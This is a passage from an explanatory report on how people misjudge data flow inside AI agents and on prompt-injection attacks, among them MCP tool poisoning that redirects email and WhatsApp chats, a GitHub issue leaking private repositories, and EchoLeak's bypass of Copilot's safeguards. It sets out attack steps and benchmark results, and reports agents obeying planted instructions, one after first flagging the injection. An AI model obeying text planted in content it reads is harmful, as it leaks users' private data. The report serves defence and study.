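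The interviews suggest how both can be true. Practitioners mostly learned what an agent did by looking at its output, its changes to files and its log. Many felt confident about those but less sure about everything else. One understood only "observable things". Another knew the principles of machine learning but not what the code editor was doing "under the hood". Almost half of the interviewees said they had only a partial understanding or none, so they rated their understanding much lower than the survey respondents did. This may be partly because an interview gives people more time to discover what they can't explain, and partly because the two groups were different people.

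Sub-agents, the helper agents that the main agent starts to handle part of a task, often several at once, were especially hard to follow. One interviewee said of sub-agents' activities and instructions, "honestly, you can't really perceive that". Another trusted the tool but said "that doesn't mean it does what it claims to", and wanted a map of the file system showing where the agent had been and what it had seen.

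Checking an agent's work doesn't necessarily reveal its data flow either. In the survey, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes and 67.0% checked its reasoning or logs, but only 26.2% of those who answered a later question said they watched which files it read. An agent could read a file of passwords, include one in a web request and still write correct code.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found a similar gap between reviewing code and reviewing actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because the heaviest users hear about more incidents and also face more requests, not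 because learning about incidents makes people careless. Still, it suggests that knowing the risks isn't enough to make developers check actions closely.

Even people who build these systems have trouble seeing what happens inside them. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built systems of several cooperating agents. Two of them wanted a history of the agents' context. One wanted to know what information an agent had at every moment, because a corrupted decision could start there. The other wanted a log of what information the agents had fetched, how they had chosen their tools and what had passed between them.

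The builders disagreed about how much of this to show users. One thought detailed transparency should go to developers first, while another complained that users can't tell where a tool's boundaries are. Naik and colleagues asked about transparency in general but didn't test whether the builders could trace data through their own systems.

Salerno and colleagues didn't test anyone's understanding either, and they warn that people usually overestimate their own understanding. They recruited respondents through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. The 73.0% therefore measures confidence among a particular group of practitioners. The respondents' answers about specific permissions are more informative because they show which features of a request people find reassuring.

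### What "read-only" promises

Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' permission questions, 98.1% were more likely to grant read-only access than other kinds of permission.

This preference is sensible because a tool that can only read a folder can't overwrite or delete its contents, which can be hard to undo. Even someone who understood information flow perfectly would prefer read-only access to full access, other things being equal, so the 98.1% isn't evidence of a mistake. Most of the same respondents would also restrict what agents can read. 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, and 58.9% said the same about email or other personal information.

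When an agent uses a hosted model, whatever it reads also goes to the company running the model. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, give the example of a .gitignore file, which tells the version-control program Git which files to leave out of a project's history. Developers often list files of passwords there. The file sets a boundary for Git, not for the agent, so a developer who believes that a coding agent can't read the listed files may accidentally send them to an outside company.

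Reading also exposes the agent to indirect prompt injection, even when its access is read-only. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes how coding assistants can follow instructions hidden in outside files and connected services and take harmful actions on a developer's machine.

Suppose a developer asks an agent why a program keeps crashing. The agent can read the project folder and fetch web pages, but it can't change anything. The attack could go like this:

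1. The agent reads the error log, which mentions a library that the developer downloaded last week.
2. It reads the library's help file. The library's author has added a line telling AI assistants to look up crashes on a certain website and to include the project's settings in the web address.
3. It reads the settings file, which contains a database password.
4. It fetches the page, and the website's owner finds the password in the address.

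Each step only reads something, and no file has changed. A careful model might well ignore the planted line, but the read-only permission would not stop a model that followed it. The permission keeps a tool from changing what it reads, but it doesn't limit how that content can influence the agent or where the agent can send it next.

Read-only access would be much safer if it applied to the whole agent and also ruled out web requests. An agent that could read the project but send nothing out, apart from its normal exchange with the model's provider, couldn't deliver the password to the attacker. The planted line could still lead it to give the developer bad advice.

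In the survey, 76.6% of developers said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. Mistakes with these requests do the most visible damage, but the crash investigation would never have produced one.

### What an isolated environment contains

In the same survey, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a permission when the agent was in a controlled or isolated environment, such as a sandbox. Three of the interviewees said they paid less attention to requests there.

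Some of this trust in sandboxes is justified, because code outside the model enforces their limits. One interviewee described an agent that had asked to delete the computer's C drive. A properly configured sandbox would protect the real drive even if someone clicked "allow".

How much else a sandbox protects depends on what the developer has put inside it and what connections lead out. For example, a sandbox containing a copy of the company's code, a login token for a mailbox and an internet connection would keep the agent away from the developer's family photos, but it wouldn't stop the agent from emailing the code to a stranger.

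The sandbox may also surround the whole agent, as NemoClaw's does, but someone worried about a web page reaching their mailbox needs a boundary inside the agent. When an agent runs in a sandbox, paying less attention makes sense for commands that could damage the computer, but much less for requests that involve a connected service.

Some limits developers set aren't enforced. Half of the survey respondents (50.5%) set limits in advance, for example through configuration or "skills", which are reusable instructions for an agent. A configuration setting may block an action, but a written instruction is only a request to the model. Claude Code, for example, reads a project's instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, where a developer might tell it not to open a certain folder. A permission rule could actually deny access to the folder, but either can seem secure to the developer who set it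 up.

Many developers write such rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 instruction files for coding agents, of which 14.8% had security-related content. Earlier researchers had classified these rules without checking whether an agent had a built-in control that could enforce them. This paper examines that question for Claude Code.

A tool's on/off switch can mislead in a similar way. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that connect models to MCP servers. Of these, 77.2% had controls for enabling and disabling tools or servers, but only 37.2% required approval before the model used a tool. In most of these applications, the model can therefore use any enabled tool without approval, including after reading something from another tool.

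### Comparing beliefs with logs

These studies are hard to combine into one account of what people believe. Sanchez and colleagues point out that researchers study mental models through drawings, interviews, rating scales and prediction tests, and that each method assumes something different about what a mental model is. A developer could sincerely tell Salerno and colleagues that they fully understood their agent, then draw it without including the company that runs the model.

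No published study appears to have compared people's beliefs about how data flows between an agent's connectors with a log of the actual flow. Wang and colleagues recorded beliefs about a single plugin at a time. Wu, Jaff and colleagues examined what Actions collect but didn't ask users what they expected. The idea that people picture walls between their connectors is therefore an inference. It fits with the drawings that leave out whole companies, the new chats people open to clear a chatbot's memory and developers' confidence in sandboxes, but none of these is a direct test.

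A direct test would be fairly simple. Participants could connect a mailbox, a folder of notes and web search to an agent, then say for each of the six directed pairs whether the first service could affect what the agent did with the second. The researchers would give the agent ordinary tasks, log what it read and did, and repeat some tasks with one service's text removed to see whether the agent's actions changed. Comparing the participants' answers with these results would show which connections people miss, and whether developers miss fewer than everyone else.

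## One MCP server changing how another server's tool is used

MCP's designers want servers to be separate. According to the Model Context Protocol's architecture page, each server should receive only the information it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. The host is supposed to control any interaction between servers and enforce the boundaries between them.

Much of this separation is real, since each server has its own connection to the host and can keep its login token private. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees MCP, the protocol's July 2026 revision also prevents attacks that rely on an application confusing one login service with another.

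The same architecture page also makes the host responsible for combining the context from all these connections. A server can't send anything to another server, but it can send text to the model that decides how to use both. The protocol can't prevent this. In the specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025), its designers wrote that MCP "cannot enforce" its security principles itself, and asked developers to build consent screens and access controls into their applications.

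Text from one MCP server can change how the agent uses another server's tool. The conversation may also leave the host. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) gives an example of a tool description that instructs the model to send the whole conversation to the server once the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The server receives the conversation from the model without ever reading it directly.

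### The adding tool and the email tool

The security company Invariant Labs tested these attacks on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) made them widely known.

The first attack needed only one server, with a tool for adding two numbers. The tool also accepted a text note, and its description included instructions for the model to read files containing the user's login keys and copy their contents into the note. Cursor asked the user to approve the tool call, but its approval window didn't show the full input, so the keys weren't visible.

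For the second attack, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server that could send email and to a hostile server with another adding tool. The adding tool's description falsely said that a technical rule required the other server's email tool to send every message to the attacker's address. The attack didn't require the agent to use the adding tool. When the user asked the agent to email a different recipient, the agent sent the message to the attacker and mentioned the change only in the details of the tool call.

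Nothing was wrong with the email server. It received a properly formed request from the user's own agent and sent the message.

### The WhatsApp demonstrations

A week later, the company tried the same idea on private messages. In the first experiment in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), the user has installed two servers, one that lets the agent read and send WhatsApp messages and one that offers a fact of the day. At installation, the second server's description mentions only the daily fact, and the user approves it. The next time the server starts, it supplies a different description, and the application doesn't notify the user.

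The model now reads a rule to send all WhatsApp messages to a certain number, supposedly a relay, and to include the user's recent chats, supposedly as proof of identity. When the user later asks the agent to message someone, the application asks for approval. The approval window shows an unfamiliar phone number and a message that seems to be just "Hi". The chats are in the same message, but a long run of spaces pushes them out of view to the right, and Cursor's window doesn't show a scrollbar. If the user approves, the chats go to the attacker as an ordinary WhatsApp message.

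The attacker gets whatever the agent retrieved when it listed the user's chats, which Invariant Labs says can be the entire chat history. WhatsApp's encryption doesn't help, because it protects a message from everyone except the sender and the recipient, and the attacker is the recipient. A sandbox around the hostile server wouldn't help either, because the attack only needs the server to supply a tool description.

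In the second experiment, the attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions instead of using a hostile server. The agent read the message when it listed the user's chats. The wording from the first experiment didn't work, so the researchers had to disguise part of the message as the end of a record in the list of chats. The agent then leaked the user's contacts. The researchers suspected that models give less authority to tool results than to tool descriptions, perhaps because of their training.

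These demonstrations showed that the attacks could work on products people were using in April 2025. Invariant Labs didn't report how often the attacks failed.

### Four routes between servers

| Route | Example | Does the agent have to call the attacker's tool? | A check that would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool's description | The adding tool's rule about email | No | Running the tool to see whether it works |
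| A tool's result | The instructions in a WhatsApp message | No, if a trusted tool returns the attacker's text | Reading every tool's description |
| A name that imitates another tool's | A second tool for sending email | Yes, by mistake | Examining each server separately |
| A description changed after approval | The fact-of-the-day server's second start | No | Reading the description at installation |

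A tool result can contain an attacker's text even when none of the servers is malicious, as happened when researchers planted instructions in a public GitHub repository. The other routes work only if the user has connected a server that is malicious or later becomes malicious.

Imitated names work because the host usually merges the tools of all its servers into one list. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that several servers may then supply tools with the same name. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example of an inexact imitation in *MCPXKIT*, a catalogue of 31 kinds of attack. The attacker names a tool to look like a newer version of the real email tool and writes in its description that the old one is unavailable.

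The agent did not need to call the hostile tool in the email attack, because the tool's rule about email was already in the model's context when it processed the user's request. A user who checks the agent's log afterwards will find only calls to the trusted server.

This is also why checking servers one at a time can fail. Testing the adding server alone will produce correct sums, because a rule about sending email does nothing until an email tool is connected, and testing the email server alone will reveal nothing to fix. Reading the adding tool's description would have exposed Invariant Labs' fairly blatant rule, but an attacker can be subtler. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) cites an attack called ShareLock that spreads its instructions across several descriptions.

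Cutting off the server that supplied the bad description is not enough either. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a formal proof that the email attack remains possible, because the harmful call goes to the trusted server.

### How often the attacks work

Several benchmarks have measured how often these attacks succeed. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) added poisoned descriptions to the tools of real servers. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) examined how the risk changes as the user connects more servers. *COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) changed only the agent's model. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) varied both the model and the framework, the software library that connects a model to its tools.

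| Benchmark | Servers and tools | Models | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025 | 45 real servers, 353 tools | 20 (some counted twice, with and without reasoning) | 36.5% on average, 72.8% for the worst model |
| *Breaking the Protocol*, January 2026 | Up to five servers at once, one of them hostile | 3 | 61.3% of cross-server attacks |
| Birhan and colleagues, October 2026 | 16 servers, 75 tools | 9 | 43.0% of attempts to alter a tool's inputs through a description |
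| Shaikh and Montaruli, November 2026 | One legitimate server with five tools, one hostile server | 18 | 22.9% overall, from 0.4% to 49.7% depending on the model |

These percentages don't form a trend, because the benchmarks count different things. *MCPTox* is the closest to the email attack. In its tests, an attack succeeded only if the agent asked to use a legitimate tool for the harmful action, and the poisoned tool itself never ran. The most effective descriptions specified when to act, what to do and why it was supposedly necessary. Bare commands taken from tests of poisoned tool results almost never worked in a description.

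In 2025, models seldom refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that more capable models were often more vulnerable, because they were better at following instructions.

That pattern no longer held in July 2026, when Shaikh and Montaruli ran their tests. Only 2 of 465 attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, 8 of 530 against Claude Opus 4.8 and 10 of 527 against Claude Sonnet 5. Other capable models did much worse, with attacks succeeding 12.4% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 44.0% against DeepSeek-V3.2. Mistral's newer large model was twice as vulnerable as the older one. Shaikh and Montaruli think the most likely explanation is that companies have invested different amounts in training their models to resist attacks. In 4 of its 10 failures, Sonnet 5 identified the prompt injection in its output and then carried it out anyway.

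The 22.9% figure includes attacks that don't involve another server's tool, and it covers several degrees of harm. In 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks, a planted secret verifiably reached the attacker's web address. Another 487 contacted that address without the secret. In the remaining 1,371, the agent made a call that the attacker wanted, such as reading a protected file, but nothing reached the address. That was partly due to the test's design. In 1,067 of those cases, the agent called a tool on the hostile server that only recorded the request, whereas a real attacker's tool could have kept whatever it received.

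COPEX also shows large differences between models. Attacks that used a description to change a tool's inputs succeeded in 0 of 15 attempts against Claude Opus 4.7, 10 of 15 against GPT-5.5 and all 15 against Gemini 3.1. The benchmark's overall attack success rate of 64.4% is less relevant here because it includes attacks on network connections and other software that no model could have resisted.

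Researchers use "shadowing" in different ways, which can make these results confusing. Invariant Labs and Guo and colleagues use it for a description that changes how the agent uses another tool. Others, including Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *MCPGuard*, also use it for a hostile tool that takes a legitimate tool's name. COPEX's "tool shadowing" category covers tools registered to stand in for legitimate ones, so its success rate of only 0.7% isn't evidence that the email attack has stopped working. In the same benchmark, tools with look-alike names succeeded 58.5% of the time, and servers with look-alike names 94.8%.

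*Breaking the Protocol* is the most useful source on how the number of servers affects attacks. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with one hostile server and no others, 58.4% with two servers in total, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. Each extra trusted server gives the hostile one more tools to misuse, which would explain the rise. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists the models used in this work as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. All three are now old, so the increase is probably a better guide to current agents than the exact percentages.

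Benchmarks have paid less attention to descriptions or behaviour that change after approval. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) criticizes existing evaluations for testing tools that are hostile from the start. Such evaluations would not cover the fact-of-the-day server, which was harmless on its first run. COPEX, published two months later, included tools that change their behaviour once the user trusts them, and these attacks succeeded 56.3% of the time.

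### Hints that work as policy

The developer of an honest server can contribute to the problem without knowing it. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) describes the common mistake of treating tool descriptions as helpful hints when they are a channel for policy, telling the agent what it must do and where it must send things.

Suppose the description of a company's messaging tool includes an instruction to post all expense reports in the finance channel. The developer thinks of this as documentation, but it works only because the model tends to follow instructions in tool descriptions, and the model may also follow those from any other server. If a hostile server's description specifies a different channel, the model has two conflicting instructions and no code controls which one it follows.

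Hao and Tan list five other pitfalls, including free-text fields for recipients, missing logs and servers that rely on the agent to restrict itself. They built deliberately flawed servers for email, documents and cryptocurrency, then ran 2,579 tests with four older OpenAI models. Attacks succeeded in 31.9% of the tests and in 22.6% of those that used poisoned descriptions or parameter lists.

The fixes averaged 27 lines of code per server. The researchers moved policy out of the descriptions and made the servers check sensitive inputs against lists of approved values. Their code checker then found none of the 29 problems it had found before. But a server that passes a code check can still be easy to misuse. In small tests of real attacks, the success rate fell from 33.3% to zero for email and from 75.0% to 50.0% for cryptocurrency, but rose from 8.3% to 25.0% for documents.

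The most convincing result came from an attack that hid a destination in an image. The original system sent its message to the attacker's channel in all five runs. The improved system still read the image and sent a message every time, but never to the attacker. A check on the destination can work no matter which text misled the model, so it would also have stopped the redirected email if the attacker's address wasn't on the approved list. This check suits a company tool with a few known destinations better than a personal mailbox, whose owner may want to write to anyone.

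According to MCP's architecture page, the host is responsible for enforcing boundaries between servers. Developers often build hosts with frameworks, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no framework that inspects tool descriptions before passing them to the model. In nine of the 12 setups they tested, including OpenAI's API with no framework, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. The rate was lower for Pydantic AI, at 16.6%, because it happens to reject duplicate tool names. The researchers sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected all of them.

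*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when it mapped published defences to the parts of an MCP system. Most protect individual tools. Fewer work in the host, the only part with visibility across all the servers.

### What each defence leaves open

The easiest defence is to tell the model to be careful. *Breaking the Protocol* tested an instruction that the agent must never pass data between servers without the user's confirmation. This reduced the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 47.2%, while the paper's proposed changes to the protocol reduced it to 8.7%.

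Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full tool descriptions, with the parts meant for the model clearly marked. Anyone who read them would have seen the rule about email. Most people probably wouldn't read them, given that only about one in six Android users looked at a much shorter list of permissions. Descriptions also don't show what a tool will later return. Showing users the complete inputs to each tool call would help with the WhatsApp attack, because they could see the hidden chats. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) compared seven MCP applications and found that some, including Gemini CLI and Langflow, still gave users only a limited view of these inputs.

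The company also recommended version pinning, in which the application stores a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the tool's description) and refuses to use the tool if the hash changes. This would have caught the fact-of-the-day server on its second start. Pinning doesn't protect against a description that was already hostile when the user approved it, or against a server on someone else's computer that changes its behaviour but keeps the same description. Honest developers update their tools too, so users would have to approve many harmless changes. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that MCP doesn't require servers to prove their identity or the integrity of what they supply, so applications have to add these checks themselves.

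Scanners look for suspicious text automatically. Shaikh and Montaruli's simple scanner, which searches descriptions for known patterns, rejected 20 of their 45 attacks, along with 9 of 125 harmless descriptions. Birhan and colleagues used a language model to scan the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results. This cut the average attack success rate across eight kinds of attack from 80.6% to 41.2%. It didn't help against descriptions that alter another tool's inputs, where 11 of 20 attacks succeeded without scanning and 12 of 20 succeeded with it. Twenty attempts are too few to measure a small benefit, but a large one should have shown up.

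Separate sessions deal with the cause more directly. If the user connects only the email server when sending email, the adding tool's description isn't in the context and can't redirect the message. Some newer agents build a comparable separation into their architecture. But an ordinary agent limited in this way can no longer combine services, and the lunch invitation to Priya needed the calendar, the notes and web search together. A file or memory that two sessions share could also carry an instruction from one to the other. Separate sessions wouldn't have stopped the second WhatsApp attack either, because it needed only one server and a message from a stranger.

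## Outside text in a trusted service: GitHub and Microsoft 365 Copilot

The stranger's WhatsApp message could mislead the agent without a hostile server because the user's own WhatsApp server delivered it. Many of the services people connect to agents can also deliver text from strangers. A mailbox password only controls who can read the mailbox, and anyone who knows the address can add to it. Someone who connects "my mailbox" probably still thinks of everything in it as on their side of the boundary, since it is behind their password.

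### A public issue and a private repository

GitHub stores software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. On a public repository, anyone with an account can open an issue, a post that usually reports a bug or asks for a feature. Proposed changes to a public project's files, called pull requests, are public too.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that begins with a GitHub issue. The researchers used an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private repositories containing personal information. They connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application through GitHub's official MCP server. Then they posted an issue on the Pacman repository with instructions for any agent that read it.

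When the user asked Claude to look at the open issues, it followed the instructions. It read the private repositories and put what it found in a pull request on the Pacman repository. Anyone could then read the user's salary, their plan to move to South America and the names of their private projects.

The owner of such an account probably pictures a wall between the private repositories and the public one. GitHub does enforce that separation for other people, but the agent was working with the owner's permissions, which cover both.

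| Step | Why it was allowed |
|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue on the public repository | GitHub lets anyone with an account do this |
| The agent reads the issue | The user asked it to, and the user's login covers the repository |
| The agent reads the private repositories | The same login covers these too |
| The agent opens a pull request on the public repository | The login allows the user to propose changes |
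| The stranger reads the pull request | The repository is public |

The attack required no flaw in the GitHub server. The heise online article *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private information because the server works through the user's account. No rule stopped the agent from reading text in a private repository and then putting it in a public one.

By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call, so an attentive user could have stopped it from reading the private repositories or opening the pull request. Invariant Labs says many people choose "Always Allow" instead, but gives no figure.

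The company concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching its server, because the agent carries the text between repositories. It recommended giving agents access only to the repositories they need and offered a rule, enforced by its own security product, that limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule would have stopped this attack when Claude tried to access a repository other than Pacman. It would also stop an agent from reusing code from one project in another when a developer asks it to.

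GitHub introduced a narrower protection in August 2025. Its hosted MCP server now checks what agents send to public repositories and blocks the call if it finds a secret, such as an access token (GitHub, 2025). Most users can override the block. GitHub presented the check as a defence against prompt injection in issues and similar public content, but acknowledged that it doesn't stop leaks of other kinds of data. A salary and a plan to emigrate aren't secrets in this sense, so the Pacman pull request would probably have gone through.

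### An email that Copilot read

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Only people inside the organization can use it, so an employee could easily picture it as an internal tool working with internal documents. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Ravia's team at Aim Security found a way for an outsider to extract data from Copilot by sending one email.

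The attack, called EchoLeak, worked like this:

1. The attacker sends an employee a long email that looks like a staff guide. It has sections on topics such as onboarding and leave, so that Copilot will consider it relevant to many different questions.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work. Copilot's search puts the email into the context along with internal documents.
3. Following the email's instructions, the model takes the most sensitive information in the context and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
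4. The employee's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address, and the information in it, to the attacker.

Researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to ask Copilot a question. The permissions here were also ordinary. The mail system accepts messages from outside, Copilot can read whatever the employee can, and browsers automatically load the images in a page.

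Microsoft had anticipated parts of this attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how it got past three safeguards. A classifier checked incoming text for prompt injections, but the email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common way. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that acted as another confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, by fetching a page from any other address on request.

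Unlike the GitHub attack, EchoLeak did use software flaws, but they were in Copilot's defences and in the route by which data left. The mailbox worked correctly, and the attacker's instructions would have reached the model even if the link filter had been perfect.

Aim Security reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public in June, and customers didn't have to do anything. Ravia says that, as far as his team knows, no administrator setting or change in user behaviour would have prevented the attack. There is no evidence that anyone used it against a real organization.

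Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from a production system. That seems too strong, since the demonstrations Willison lists go back to April 2023. Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks needed the user to direct the chatbot to malicious material or could extract only certain data. EchoLeak was also limited, since it could take only what was in the model's context, such as the chat history and the documents Copilot had retrieved, not everything the employee had permission to open.

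Microsoft's fixes mostly targeted the route by which data could leave. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips the uncommon links and embedded images from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude outside communications from some of Copilot's work. This addresses the cause more directly, but an assistant that ignores outside email is of little use to someone whose job is answering customers.

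### What a login establishes

A service can use a login to identify whose authority an agent is using, but not who wrote the text the agent finds there. With the same valid login, the agent can read emails from anyone who has written to the mailbox, calendar invitations from other people, and comments that people outside the company left on shared documents.

Ravia calls it an "LLM scope violation" when untrusted text makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He thinks an email from outside an organization shouldn't be able to direct a model to the organization's internal data.

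To enforce that principle, a system has to know where each piece of text came from. Services often have this information, since an email has a sender and an issue has an author. But if a customer sends a complaint to a salesperson, who pastes it into a shared document, the document's author is the salesperson. A system that trusts text from colleagues would then trust the customer's words too. To prevent this, a label would have to follow the text through each copy, as TaintDroid's labels followed data through a phone.

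Reddy and Gujral suggest wrapping outside text in tags and instructing the model never to treat it as a command. This is easy to add, but the tags, like role markers, would only guide the model.

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

In July 2026, Manifold Security reported an attack on Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude read pages and act on websites where the user is already logged in. The attack came from another extension in the same browser and didn't involve planting any text.

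It followed a flaw called ClaudeBleed. According to the security company LayerX, Claude's extension accepted messages from the claude.ai website without checking which script on the page had sent them. Other extensions can run scripts on web pages, so one could give Claude instructions as if it were Anthropic's site. Anthropic responded in May by allowing the page to start only nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar.

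Manifold found that another extension could still start the nine tasks, because Anthropic's change had limited what scripts could request without restricting which scripts could make requests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude's extension starts a task when someone clicks a certain button on claude.ai, and that a hostile extension able to run scripts on the site can create that button and simulate a click. Browsers mark simulated clicks so that programs can tell them from real ones, but Claude's extension didn't check the mark. Manifold demonstrated the trigger with six lines of code.

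Someone using Claude for Chrome probably assumes that only they can start a task on claude.ai. As with the mailbox, the extension trusted actions on the site without checking who was taking them. Every permission was valid, because the user had allowed the other extension to run on the site and Claude to use Gmail.

The attack worked only if the user had already installed a hostile extension with access to claude.ai. In the default mode, an approval box still appeared before Claude read anything, though it would have looked like a request for one of Claude's normal tasks. In the optional "Act without asking" mode, the task ran without this box. Even then, the attacker would presumably need another way to get the result out of Claude's panel.

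Manifold reported the problem on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day but closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying issue under ClaudeBleed. The Hacker News unpacked the version released on July 7 and found that the extension still didn't check for simulated clicks. There was no patch as of July 14. In *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, Arntz (2026) advised people to remove extensions they didn't recognize and to consider disabling Claude for Chrome on computers with sensitive accounts until Anthropic released a fuller fix.

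Other browsers have similar problems. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) reported in September that researchers had used a single extension to hijack AI features in five products, including Chrome, Edge and Comet. In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that an extension able to control claude.ai could make Claude's desktop application run code, even on a different computer signed in to the same account. The attack used a feature called Dispatch, which Anthropic is retiring, but Weizman notes that other Claude features also let the web control an agent on a computer.

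### How well current models resist

The GitHub and Copilot attacks worked because a model obeyed text it should have treated as information. If companies can train models not to do this, it may not matter much that users have the wrong picture of the boundaries inside agents. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the company's Boris Cherny said he was most excited that it was "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

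Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for late 2025 from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. VentureBeat covered Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and The Decoder covered Opus 5. The newest results in the table come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, published in August, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September.

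| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with 10, 63% with 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% with one attempt, 78.6% with 200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 2.0% with 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's newer, harder test | 3.8% without added safeguards, 0% with them |
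| Claude Fable 5 | The same harder test | 0.3% with added safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.21% per query |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 selected attacks | 8.5% with 15 attempts |

The previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed 3.77% of the time against the automated attacker and 27.0% in the Gray Swan test. Anthropic's added safeguards include a probe that looks for injections in what Claude reads and a classifier that checks each action before it happens. The few attacks that still worked against Fable 5 were in low-severity scenarios.

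These results depend heavily on the attacks used. No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in the browser scenarios, but when Anthropic switched to stronger attacks from professional testers, some worked against the model without its safeguards. Even with no successes, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% (at 95% confidence) if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks. Real attackers don't choose at random, so their success rate could be higher.

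### Whether the attacks adapted

Most of these tests don't reproduce a determined attacker, who studies a defence and changes the attack until it works. Gray Swan's attacks on Astra came from competitions held earlier in 2026, so nobody had designed them to beat the finished model. OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, is a model trained to find weaknesses, but OpenAI also trains its models against it, and Astra may do worse against an unfamiliar attacker. OpenAI describes attackers that adjust to the model's answers in its tests of users seeking harmful help, but not in its tests of indirect prompt injection. Anthropic doesn't say that its professional testers could revise their attacks after seeing the safeguards block them.

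Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for the earlier Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. This result is encouraging, but coding seems to be an easier setting to defend. Opus 4.6 also resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but did badly when it operated a screen.

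### A small rate over many attacks

If each attack succeeds with probability p, and attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of n attacks succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success rate per attack | 10 attacks | 100 attacks | 1,000 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | 2.1% | 19.0% | 87.8% |
| 0.3% | 3.0% | 26.0% | 95.0% |
| 3.8% | 32.1% | 97.9% | almost 100% |

Here n counts attacks that reach the model, and most emails aren't attacks. For someone whose agent meets three attacks a year, the risk is small at a rate of 0.21% and much higher at 3.8%.

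The formula also tends to overestimate the risk from repeated attempts. From Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 4.7% for one attempt, it predicts 38% for 10 attempts and 99% for 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. This is probably because attempts aren't independent. Some situations are easy to exploit, so an attack works early, while in others attacks keep failing. But an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts.

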